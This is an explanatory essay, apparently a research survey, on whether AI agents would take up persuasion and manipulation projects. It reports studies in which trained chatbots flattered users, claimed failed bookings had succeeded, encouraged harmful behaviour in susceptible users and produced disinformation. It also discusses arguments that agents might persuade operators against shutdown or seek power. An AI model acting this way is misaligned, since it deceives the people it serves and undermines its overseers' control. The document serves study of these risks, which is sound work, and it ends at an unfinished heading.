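# Would AI agents take up persuasion and manipulation projects? Incentives, alternatives and evidence

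## What counts as a persuasion or manipulation project

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or running code, to reach a goal. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that lets it use tools. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) describes a shift towards systems that plan, coordinate and carry out complex workflows with less human oversight. A chatbot that answers a question about train times is barely an agent, but a system that books the journey, detects a cancellation and writes to the hotel for a refund is one.

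The word "goal" need not imply feelings or wishes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a behavioural test from earlier work, in which a system is roughly an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. If the hotel ignores email but answers the phone, and the system switches to the phone, it makes sense to treat the refund as its goal, whatever is happening inside it.

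Many goals depend on other people, because people control budgets, permits, passwords and votes. An agent whose goal depends on a manager's approval could do the job within the existing budget, look for another way to reach the goal, or try to change the manager's mind. Trying to change the manager's mind becomes a persuasion project when the agent plans a series of actions to change what particular people believe or do. One warm sentence in a reply is not a project, though it could be a step in one.

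### Where the definitions differ

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example through false identities or pressure on a weakness. Deception, the most common kind of manipulation in this literature, means causing someone to believe something the sender thinks is false. Coercion changes what someone does by threatening or imposing harm. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to change a group's views or behaviour, and it may use all of these.

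Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and defines manipulation separately as influence that works by deceiving them. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses the word for a loose family of abilities centred on "directed social influence and manipulation", including relationship-building, attention hijacking, mass persuasion and outright deception.

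El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, take an intermediate position in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They divide influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They admit that these two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites real health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

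A different cut comes from Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, who study AI agents influencing other AI agents. They sort influence by the process that changes the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception feeds the target false premises, and coercion alters the target's incentives through threats and costs. There is no separate box for manipulation. So social pressure counts as a persuasion technique in this scheme, while Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, list pressure to conform among their eight manipulative cues. A reader who compares a "persuasion" score from one group with a "manipulation" score from the other may be looking at the same behaviour twice. (Other splits exist too: *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to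 Influence Humans*, a talk that the organisation FAR.AI published, divides the field into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking.)

Coercion is the easiest case to separate from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that it leaves the victim's reasoning intact, because the victim weighs the options correctly and picks the only tolerable one. The two still overlap in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists threatening to withdraw friendship, or emotional blackmail, as a manipulative tactic, even though it clearly relies on a threat, as coercion does.

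### Four test cases

An agent that a company uses to sell a product is running a persuasion project under any definition that includes honest argument, because it plans, contacts particular people and aims to get them to buy. Whether the project is also manipulation depends on how the agent sells. Accurate claims about the product are persuasion even in Simon's narrow sense. An invented deadline or a false claim that only two units remain is manipulation, and false urgency is one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count.

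Appeals to emotion are harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking, which give most smokers no new information but do not clearly manipulate them. Anthropic permits its Claude models to appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Similarly, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a system that appeals to emotions but stays transparent and accurate falls outside the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. The ban also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so an agent that lies to sell a toaster would be manipulative in the everyday sense but probably not fall under the ban.

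An agent that sends a decision-maker a true and relevant argument is persuading, not manipulating, under every definition above. For example, an agent that runs data-processing jobs might send the manager who sets its computing budget correct figures on how long jobs have waited. This may still be a persuasion project if the agent has planned whom to write to, when, and with which figures. Honest projects belong in the inquiry because an agent could gain a good deal of influence without saying anything false.

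Someone can also manipulate people using only true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants a friend to miss a flight can list real, recent plane crashes. Anthropic's standard for Claude rules this out, since it forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, flag a claim as false when the documents in the scenario contradict it, so their check would probably miss a misleading selection of true facts. If the data-processing agent reported only the worst week of the year, it would violate Anthropic's standard but probably pass theirs.

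In the third case, the same agent sends the same true argument from three invented people. The manager is now wrong about who holds the argument, and that false belief makes the request seem more likely to be sound. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the manager starts at even odds on whether the request is sound, and that an independent endorsement is twice as likely when a request is sound as when it isn't. One letter moves the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Three letters that seem independent move them to 8 to 1, or 89%. The manager updates correctly on each letter, but the last 22 percentage points come from invented endorsements.

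On the process-based split, this is deception. For El-Sayed and colleagues it is manipulation by misrepresentation, and in Simon's sense it stops being persuasion, because the manager can inspect the argument but not the crowd behind it. The case is also evidence against any definition that requires manipulation to bypass reason, because the trick works only on a manager who reasons well enough to give weight to independent agreement. A usable definition therefore needs the words "or exploits". Linch recounts a real use of invented identities, in which researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, some of which posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

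The fourth case is the awkward one: an agent that flatters a user because flattery earns good ratings. The flattery may involve no plan at all. Smith and colleagues define influence as strategic and deliberate steering, so a reflex of praise falls outside their scheme. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, drop intent on purpose and ask about effects. On their definition a signal is deceptive if three things hold:

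- the receiver's response brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
- the response is reasonable given what the receiver now believes;
- that belief departs from the sender's own.

If a system tells a user that a weak essay is excellent, and the user believes it and gives a high rating, the case meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the system itself rates the essay as weak. The praise is deceptive in this functional sense if the system would grade the same essay poorly when a stranger submitted it, but it is a mistake if the system overrates every essay.

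Effects also count under the European ban, which the guidelines say can apply even when the company that provides or deploys the system never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. That seems right for law. But predicting what an agent will do next depends heavily on whether it flatters by reflex or as part of a plan, and the phrase "because flattery earns good ratings" could describe either.

### Three origins of a project

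Any of these projects can begin in one of three ways: the operator (the person or company that runs the agent) orders it, training has made it a habit, or the agent chooses it as a means to another goal. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney distinguishes more broadly between people who use AI to deceive and agentic systems that might deceive for their own ends.

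Carroll and colleagues say that habits of manipulation can come from imitation, since novels and web pages are full of people manipulating each other, and from training on human approval, which can reward manipulation when it wins approval. The flattering agent is most likely a case of habit. Their example of manipulation as a chosen means is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and take territory, and misleading an ally helps a player win.

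An agent can send the same message out of habit or by choice, but its response to a change in circumstances should show which it was. Suppose the manager's opinion no longer affects the budget, and the agent knows this. An agent that wrote to the manager to get more computing power should stop, while one with a habit of pleading will probably carry on. The results would be less clear in a real experiment, partly because a habit that training has rewarded may also be sensitive to context.

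Some projects are partly ordered and partly the agent's choice. For example, a charity may tell an agent to raise donations without saying how, and the agent may invent an orphan to attract donors. The agent then chose to manipulate people when the operator had only ordered persuasion. Whether AI agents would take up persuasion and manipulation is mainly a question about habit and choice, including partial choices like this one. Campaigns that people order from start to finish are weak evidence of what an agent would do unasked, but they are useful evidence of what such projects can achieve, and so of what an agent could gain from them.

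### Incentive, capability and propensity

An incentive is a feature of the agent's situation or training that makes an action raise its expected payoff, whether or not the agent acts on it. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions through facts about the world to the quantity that training optimises. The agent has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decision, through that fact, to its payoff. For the data-processing agent, the path runs from its message to the manager's opinion, then to the budget, and then to finished jobs. Removing any of these arrows removes the incentive to influence the manager's opinion by that route. The diagram shows that a route exists but not how much the agent would gain from it, and researchers may disagree about which arrows to draw for a real training process.

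Capability is how well an agent can do something when it tries. Propensity is how often it tries when nobody has told it to. The same data-processing agent can have any one of the three alone:

- **Incentive only.** The manager's approval would speed up the jobs, but the agent writes clumsy, unconvincing messages when asked and never tries to sway anyone unasked.
- **Capability only.** The agent can write superb appeals on request. A fixed formula sets its budget, so it has nothing to gain from the manager's opinion, and it leaves the manager alone.
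- **Propensity only.** The same formula sets the budget, yet the agent keeps sending urgent pleas, a habit left over from training, and the pleas move nobody.

Chen and colleagues use a related scheme of incentive, capability and trigger, where a trigger is an outside condition such as a gap in supervision. They claim that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive once triggered. This is too strong because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a system may fail to pursue an incentive due to limited data, insufficient training or a search that led to another strategy.

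Readers often treat an experiment that measures one of the three as evidence about another. Smith and colleagues told their agents to persuade, deceive or coerce. In three settings where one AI agent reviewed another's request, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by about 31 percentage points, though these agents also had more chances to win approval than the comparison group. This result concerns capability against AI reviewers and doesn't show how often an agent would try to deceive without being told to.

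Akbulut and colleagues come closer to measuring propensity. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro talk with people about public policy, finance and health, in experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that was told to use manipulative cues. Others talked with one that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of responses under the explicit instructions and 8.8% with the goal alone, as counted by another AI model. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views on policy or their willingness to act. In finance and health, the explicit instructions made the model more effective on some measures, so the frequency of manipulation is an unreliable but not irrelevant guide to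 its success.

Even the 8.8% is not quite propensity as defined above, because the researchers gave the model its persuasion project. The figure measures how often the model used manipulative means to carry out that project. The experiment could not observe whether an agent would start such a project itself.

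## How training can reward a system for changing people

Training can push a system towards influencing people even when nobody asked for it and the system has no plan of its own. A chatbot in training produces many replies, a person or another model scores them, and the training process makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score depends on someone's reaction, a reply can score well because it is good or because it has changed how that person reacts. The training process receives only the score, so it reinforces both kinds of reply. An agent might also choose to influence people as a means to some further goal.

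### From message to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such cases before training a system. It uses causal influence diagrams, the same kind used to trace the data-processing agent's route from message to budget. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe when it decides.

In the diagram for a chatbot that learns from ratings, the message affects the user's opinion, which affects the user's rating, which determines the reward. Another arrow runs directly from the message to the rating, because a clear and correct answer can earn a good rating without changing the user's opinion.

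The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if it can gain by changing that opinion, which lies on the path from its action to its reward. The formal definition separates this route from all the others. Suppose the system follows its best available policy. Now swap in the opinion that some other message *d* would have caused, and keep every other effect of the original message as it was. If the expected reward changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the incentive exists. With *U* for the reward, *X* for the opinion and *o* for what the system observes, the condition is:

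$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

So a system has an incentive to change a user's opinion only if the change would increase its reward and the system can bring it about. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It can't change the opinions a user held before seeing any posts, even though those affect the clicks, but it can change the opinions the user holds afterwards. The researchers suggest that such a system might show posts that stir strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

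They also prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when it contains such a path from decision to reward. Here, "allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive, though with other numbers changing the user might earn no extra reward. The proofs cover a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a long conversation can count as one.

### A conversation with two turns

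Suppose a user rates an honest reply 0.6 in each of two turns (the numbers are only illustrative). A flattering reply also earns 0.6 in the first turn, but it changes what the user wants. The user gets used to praise and rates the next flattering reply 0.8.

If training counts only the first turn, both replies score 0.6 and training favours neither. If it counts the total, honesty scores 1.2 and flattery scores 1.4, so training favours flattery, even though nobody wrote "make the user want praise" into the reward.

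The formal test gives the same result. If the policy flattered twice but the user kept the wants they would have had after an honest first reply, the second flattering reply would earn 0.6, and the total would fall from 1.4 to 1.2. So the whole advantage of flattery comes from the change in the user.

Influencing a user can also lower the reward at first. If the user initially disliked flattery and rated it 0.3, flattery would earn less in total than the alternative over two turns (1.1 versus 1.2) but more over three (1.9 versus 1.8). In general, changing the user increases total reward once the gains in later turns exceed the initial loss.

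### Why training on single replies may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system can have an incentive to change its users even when its developer rewards only the current reply. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. The audience can become more predictable because the less predictable users leave or because the interests of the remaining users change.

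Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner does not respond to it, and would not however much capacity and experience it had. Training based only on immediate results can hide an incentive. To find out what makes learners respond to it again, they built a prediction task so simple that any response would almost certainly be visible. The learner had to predict two random quantities, and the most accurate guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict.

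Under ordinary training, the learners didn't use the opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the measure of performance, but many learners began making the bad guess that improved their later results. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into that simulation, so the result shows selection amplifying drift but can't show how much real news feeds change their readers.

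The result probably matters for ordinary product development too. A company could train each version of a chatbot on single replies, then keep the version that retains the most users after a month. That would be a slow, manual form of the same selection, and it could favour versions that change users even though no engineer had put long-term engagement into the reward.

Lengthening the horizon (the number of steps whose rewards training adds up) has mixed effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the 2023 work on manipulation, distinguishes several. A longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives the system time to recover the reward it gave up to influence the person. The paper proves a version of this for a simple case in which the person changes once and cannot change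 back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

Yet a longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Clickbait attracts clicks today but loses readers' trust later, so a system rewarded only for today's clicks will favour it, while one also rewarded for later clicks may not. And a single-step horizon gives no protection when the message influences the user before they rate it. If a confident tone persuades the user that a wrong answer is right, the system is rewarded for it within the same turn.

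### Which version of the user should count

In the two-turn example, the user really is more satisfied at the end and the ratings are sincere, so the system hasn't simply cheated. The extra 0.2 for flattery appears only when the user judges by the standards that the flattery produced, since flattery and honesty tie at 1.2 by the standards the user held at the start.

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematical model of a decision problem. In the usual model, the system's actions change the state of the world and one fixed reward function scores the results. In theirs, the actions can also change the state of the person, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state of the person comes with its own reward function. Scoring every moment by the person as they are at that moment gives one total, and scoring every moment by the person as they were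 at the start gives another:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here θ is the state of the person, *s* the state of the world and *a* the system's action. The choice between θ<sub>t</sub> and θ<sub>0</sub> can reverse which behaviour is best.

Their example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy video at minus 100 because he doesn't want to see it. Once it has changed him, he scores each further one at plus 100. A system that adds up his scores as they come in will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring every video by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if the system had started with Bob after his conversion, the same rule would keep him a conspiracy theorist and pull him back if he drifted away.

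Following a person's original preferences can also cause trouble when nobody has tampered with them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that follows his original preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

The paper compares eight candidate rules and finds a flaw in each.

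| Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn the person into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Manipulation pays as long as it works, even over one step |
| The person at the start | Early wishes become locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help the person develop further, and some unwanted influence still pays |
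| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only course left |
| The person now, with no regard for later | Clickbait still pays, and the system becomes less capable |
| One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| Every version, so that none would be better off without the system | Doing nothing may again be the only course left |

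Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the second rule, because people judge a reply after reading it. This seems plausible for the user's opinion of the reply, but less so for lasting preferences, which a single exchange may hardly change.

The scores alone also cannot show which influence is legitimate. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves would get the same scores as the conspiracy videos, but they would be good teaching. Distinguishing the two requires a judgment about which changes are good for people, or about which ways of changing them are acceptable. The training process will not include that judgment unless its designers find a way to build it in.

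### Training on user feedback

The theory shows that the incentive can exist, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a real training method produces a system that acts on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on these labels. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

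They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

- **Therapy.** Users who were struggling with gambling, drinking, theft or violence wanted encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it, and in one case advised a pharmacist on how to take medication from her workplace without anyone noticing.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all.
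- **Advice.** Users were undecided about a risky step, such as trying cigarettes. The simulation gave those who took it a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, including extreme ones.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

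In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then tested the therapy setting with only a small share of such users. When they made up 2% of all users, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, and it treated nearly everyone else properly.

An example, again with invented numbers, helps explain why so few susceptible users are enough. Suppose every user rates honest advice 0.6, while harmful encouragement earns 0.9 from the susceptible 2% and 0.2 from everyone else. Encouraging everyone would earn an average of about 0.21, far less than honesty. Encouraging only the susceptible users would earn 0.606. That raises the average by only 0.006, but it raises each susceptible user's rating by 0.3, which is a clear training signal if the system can tell these users apart. A company watching average satisfaction would probably barely notice the change.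 Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it either, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

The chatbot needed some clue about which users were susceptible. In the main runs, a profile described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but an arbitrary clue also worked. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the pattern faster than it had from the description "gullible". In another follow-up, the opening messages were identical and only the conversation could reveal who was susceptible. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

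The harmful behaviour may have been a learned habit rather than a plan. Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. The training had not used written reasoning, so the researchers suspect that the model was constructing reasons for behaviour that training had already fixed. They also caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

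In most of these results, the chatbot exploits people as they already are. The gambler wanted encouragement before the conversation began, and the traveller with no ticket holds a false belief but wants the same trip as before. The researchers draw a similar distinction, calling the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserving "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes of preference. Only the advice setting comes close to the two-turn example, because the chatbot gained later ratings by altering what the user did first.

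### Training on sales, votes and attention

The reward can also be an audience's choice instead of a rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what audience members thought of each message.

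The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, another model checked their messages against the source material for false or harmful content. The abstract pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in harm from different training runs, so the figures are better compared run by run. These are the results for text feedback, where the gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

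| Task and model | Gain | Kind of falsehood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

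The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. More than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Qwen and Llama both used more populist campaign language and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Llama's disinformation on social media was the only measured harm that fell.

El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they become more competitive. The results mostly point that way, but the sales figures fit less well. Qwen's sales barely rose, yet it misrepresented products more often, while Llama's sales rose a good deal with only a small increase in misrepresentation. If falsehoods won customers, one would expect sales and misrepresentation to rise together more closely. Some of the increase in misrepresentation might occur because training rewards vivid detail, and some of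 the details happen to be false. The paper includes an example that looks like this, in which the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The check is also a little unreliable at these low rates. People reviewed ten positive and ten negative examples for each kind of harm and mostly agreed with the automatic labels, but ten negative examples can't rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent, which is about as large as the rates in the table.

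### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become strikingly flattering. OpenAI said publicly that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

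The mechanism closely fits the diagram, with a path from message to rating to reward. The trial matters too, because a company that releases whichever version users prefer is using their reactions to choose a model a second time. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The model also flattered users in general, so the episode is weak evidence that training teaches models to target vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

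### Do simulated users exaggerate the effect?

One objection is that both experiments found manipulation because their designers built audiences that reward it. This is partly true of the 2024 experiment, and Williams and colleagues concede much of it. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting harmful choices reliably led to pleasant experiences. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would. The rates of harm in their simulations therefore don't predict the rates in a real product.

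The result with 2% of users answers part of the objection, because a sceptic would have to claim that almost nobody rewards bad advice, which is hard to believe of people with an addiction. But the result comes only from the therapy setting, and it depends on the chatbot recognising which users reward bad advice. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish these users from the others in one turn, but managed in two.

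The booking case is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a particular weakness in the user. Anyone who can't see the error message may thank an assistant that says the booking succeeded. A real traveller would find out at the airport and might complain. But the complaint can correct the chatbot only if it reaches the training data, and a rating given right after the conversation arrives much earlier.

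Simulated audiences may also differ from real ones in other ways. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabricated claims, which might reduce the harm, and that a simulated audience may prefer messages that match its own style. To test whether the gains carried over to real audiences, they showed people pairs of product descriptions from the original and the trained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is decent evidence that training made the descriptions more appealing to real people. It is little evidence about the falsehoods, because participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy.

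Some evidence of deception comes from real people rather than simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. These judges were in one respect harder to mislead than ordinary users, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it and can't tailor its approach. This study and the GPT-4o episode make it unlikely that simulation accounts for the whole effect. The size of the effect in current systems is much less certain, because both simulation experiments used models that were small even when they were new.

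The simulations may even understate the problem for lasting changes to what people want, but nobody has shown this. The two-turn example suggests that the incentive to make such changes should often grow as training adds up rewards over more turns. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. They may well be right, but their experiment doesn't support that prediction, even if unstable training explains the result.

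## The argument that influence over people serves many goals

An agent could decide to influence people as part of a plan, even if its training never rewarded it for pleasing anyone. The data-processing agent described earlier, for example, values its manager's good opinion only as a way to get more computing power.

The same reasoning seems to work for many other goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease, win a contract or keep a website running will also meet people who can help or obstruct it. If so, one could predict something about an agent while knowing little about what it wants. Written out, the argument has five premises:

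1. The agent has a goal whose success depends on events beyond the present exchange.
2. People control things that would help, such as money, permissions, computing power or the decision to shut the agent down.
3. The agent can change what those people do by communicating with them.
4. Doing so beats the agent's other options.
5. Nothing in the agent's values or training rules it out.

If all five are true, the agent has a reason to influence people. None of them mentions lying.

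### From "drives" to social influence

The idea is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His examples include protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

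Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five that Bostrom lists are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner tug. People file tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of other things they want.

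*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists influence over people, along with money and computing power, among the resources that a capable planner would find useful. Carlsmith says an AI system could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. Wider influence might mean steering political debate, lobbying against monitoring, or helping a favoured candidate or company. He offers these as illustrations and warns that seeking power is far from the same as gaining it.

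Influence is usually one step further from the goal than resources are, since the agent must change the manager's mind before it gets any computing power. That step can fail, so an argument for seeking resources is weaker when applied to persuading people. But sending a message takes very little effort.

Carlsmith illustrates the general pattern with a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves with blocks, and later to lock away the ramps that the seekers had used to get in. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning this involved. Influencing people also differs from moving blocks because a person, such as a manager, can wonder why someone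 is trying to influence them.

### Goals that outlast the conversation

In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and sets out conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Some conditions concern agency. The system must be able to search over plans, its behaviour must come from that search, it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the search must include plans to go rogue. Other conditions concern motivation. The system must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A coding task due in ten minutes fails this last condition, because extra computing power might help but the system may not have time to get it by hacking.

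Much of the work people give agents is like the coding task, which is a serious difficulty for the argument. An agent that books a train has no goal that depends on what happens next year. Carlsmith agrees that many useful tasks are too short to make a large grab for resources worthwhile, but he expects demand for longer ones, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A system might also end up with a longer horizon than its designers intended, for instance if it learned to minimise harm and applied that goal to the distant future.

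Persuasion also takes less time than most ways of gaining power. An agent would struggle to break into a data centre in ten minutes, but it can ask a colleague for access in one message and may get an answer within two minutes. An agent with a short deadline therefore has no time for a long campaign, but it can still make a request or tell a lie.

A goal can be limited in amount as well as in time. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. But he says this would happen only if acquiring them had no relevant downside and the agent had nothing better to do. Real actions nearly always have some downside. An agent that needed one approval might send a second message to make sure of it, but it seems to have little reason to launch a persuasion campaign.

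### What people control

The claim that people control useful things can be true but uninformative. Gallow shows this in *Instrumental Divergence* for the related claim about power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then power is useful to every agent by definition. Birthday candles that require no sacrifice are useful in the same sense, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile them. "Influence over people" can become just as uninformative. The premise helps predict what an agent will do only if it identifies a particular person who controls something the agent lacks.

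Often an agent doesn't need to influence anyone to reach its goal. Gallow describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or talking at length with the grocer would only delay the delivery. Operators usually give an agent the permissions that a routine task needs, so it may have nothing to ask for.

But if the shop is closed or the card fails, the delivery may depend on somebody's decision. Someone can also nearly always decide to shut the agent down, which would leave the milk undelivered. This gives the agent a reason to care what its operator thinks, though that reason may be weaker than it seems. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so the survival of one particular copy need not be important. If another copy will take up the task tomorrow, the agent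 gains little by persuading the operator not to shut it down tonight. It would gain more from persuasion if the operator planned to cancel the task or change the agent's goal.

Automation could weaken the premise over time. Carlsmith expects AI systems to find automated factories, laboratories and power grids easier to control than ones that need human labour. If fewer people are needed to run such infrastructure, an agent has fewer people to win over, although those who keep authority over automated systems may become more important.

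### Whether messages move people

An agent that needs something from people may not be persuasive enough to get it by talking to them. Carlsmith remarks that a great hacker who writes poorly would not be very threatening if they sought power through journalism. Similarly, an agent could be excellent at chemistry but bad at judging what a worried official wants to hear. Carlsmith sees such uneven skills as a possible safety measure, because a system skilled at one kind of science but not at social persuasion could still help cure cancer.

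The reply is that most current agents are built around language models, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Making an agent that couldn't write a decent persuasive appeal would probably take deliberate effort. The next section covers experiments that measured how much such appeals influence people.

But an agent's choice depends on how persuasive it thinks it is. If it misjudges this, it will either try to persuade people and fail, or leave them alone when it could have persuaded them.

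### Useful to have or worth pursuing

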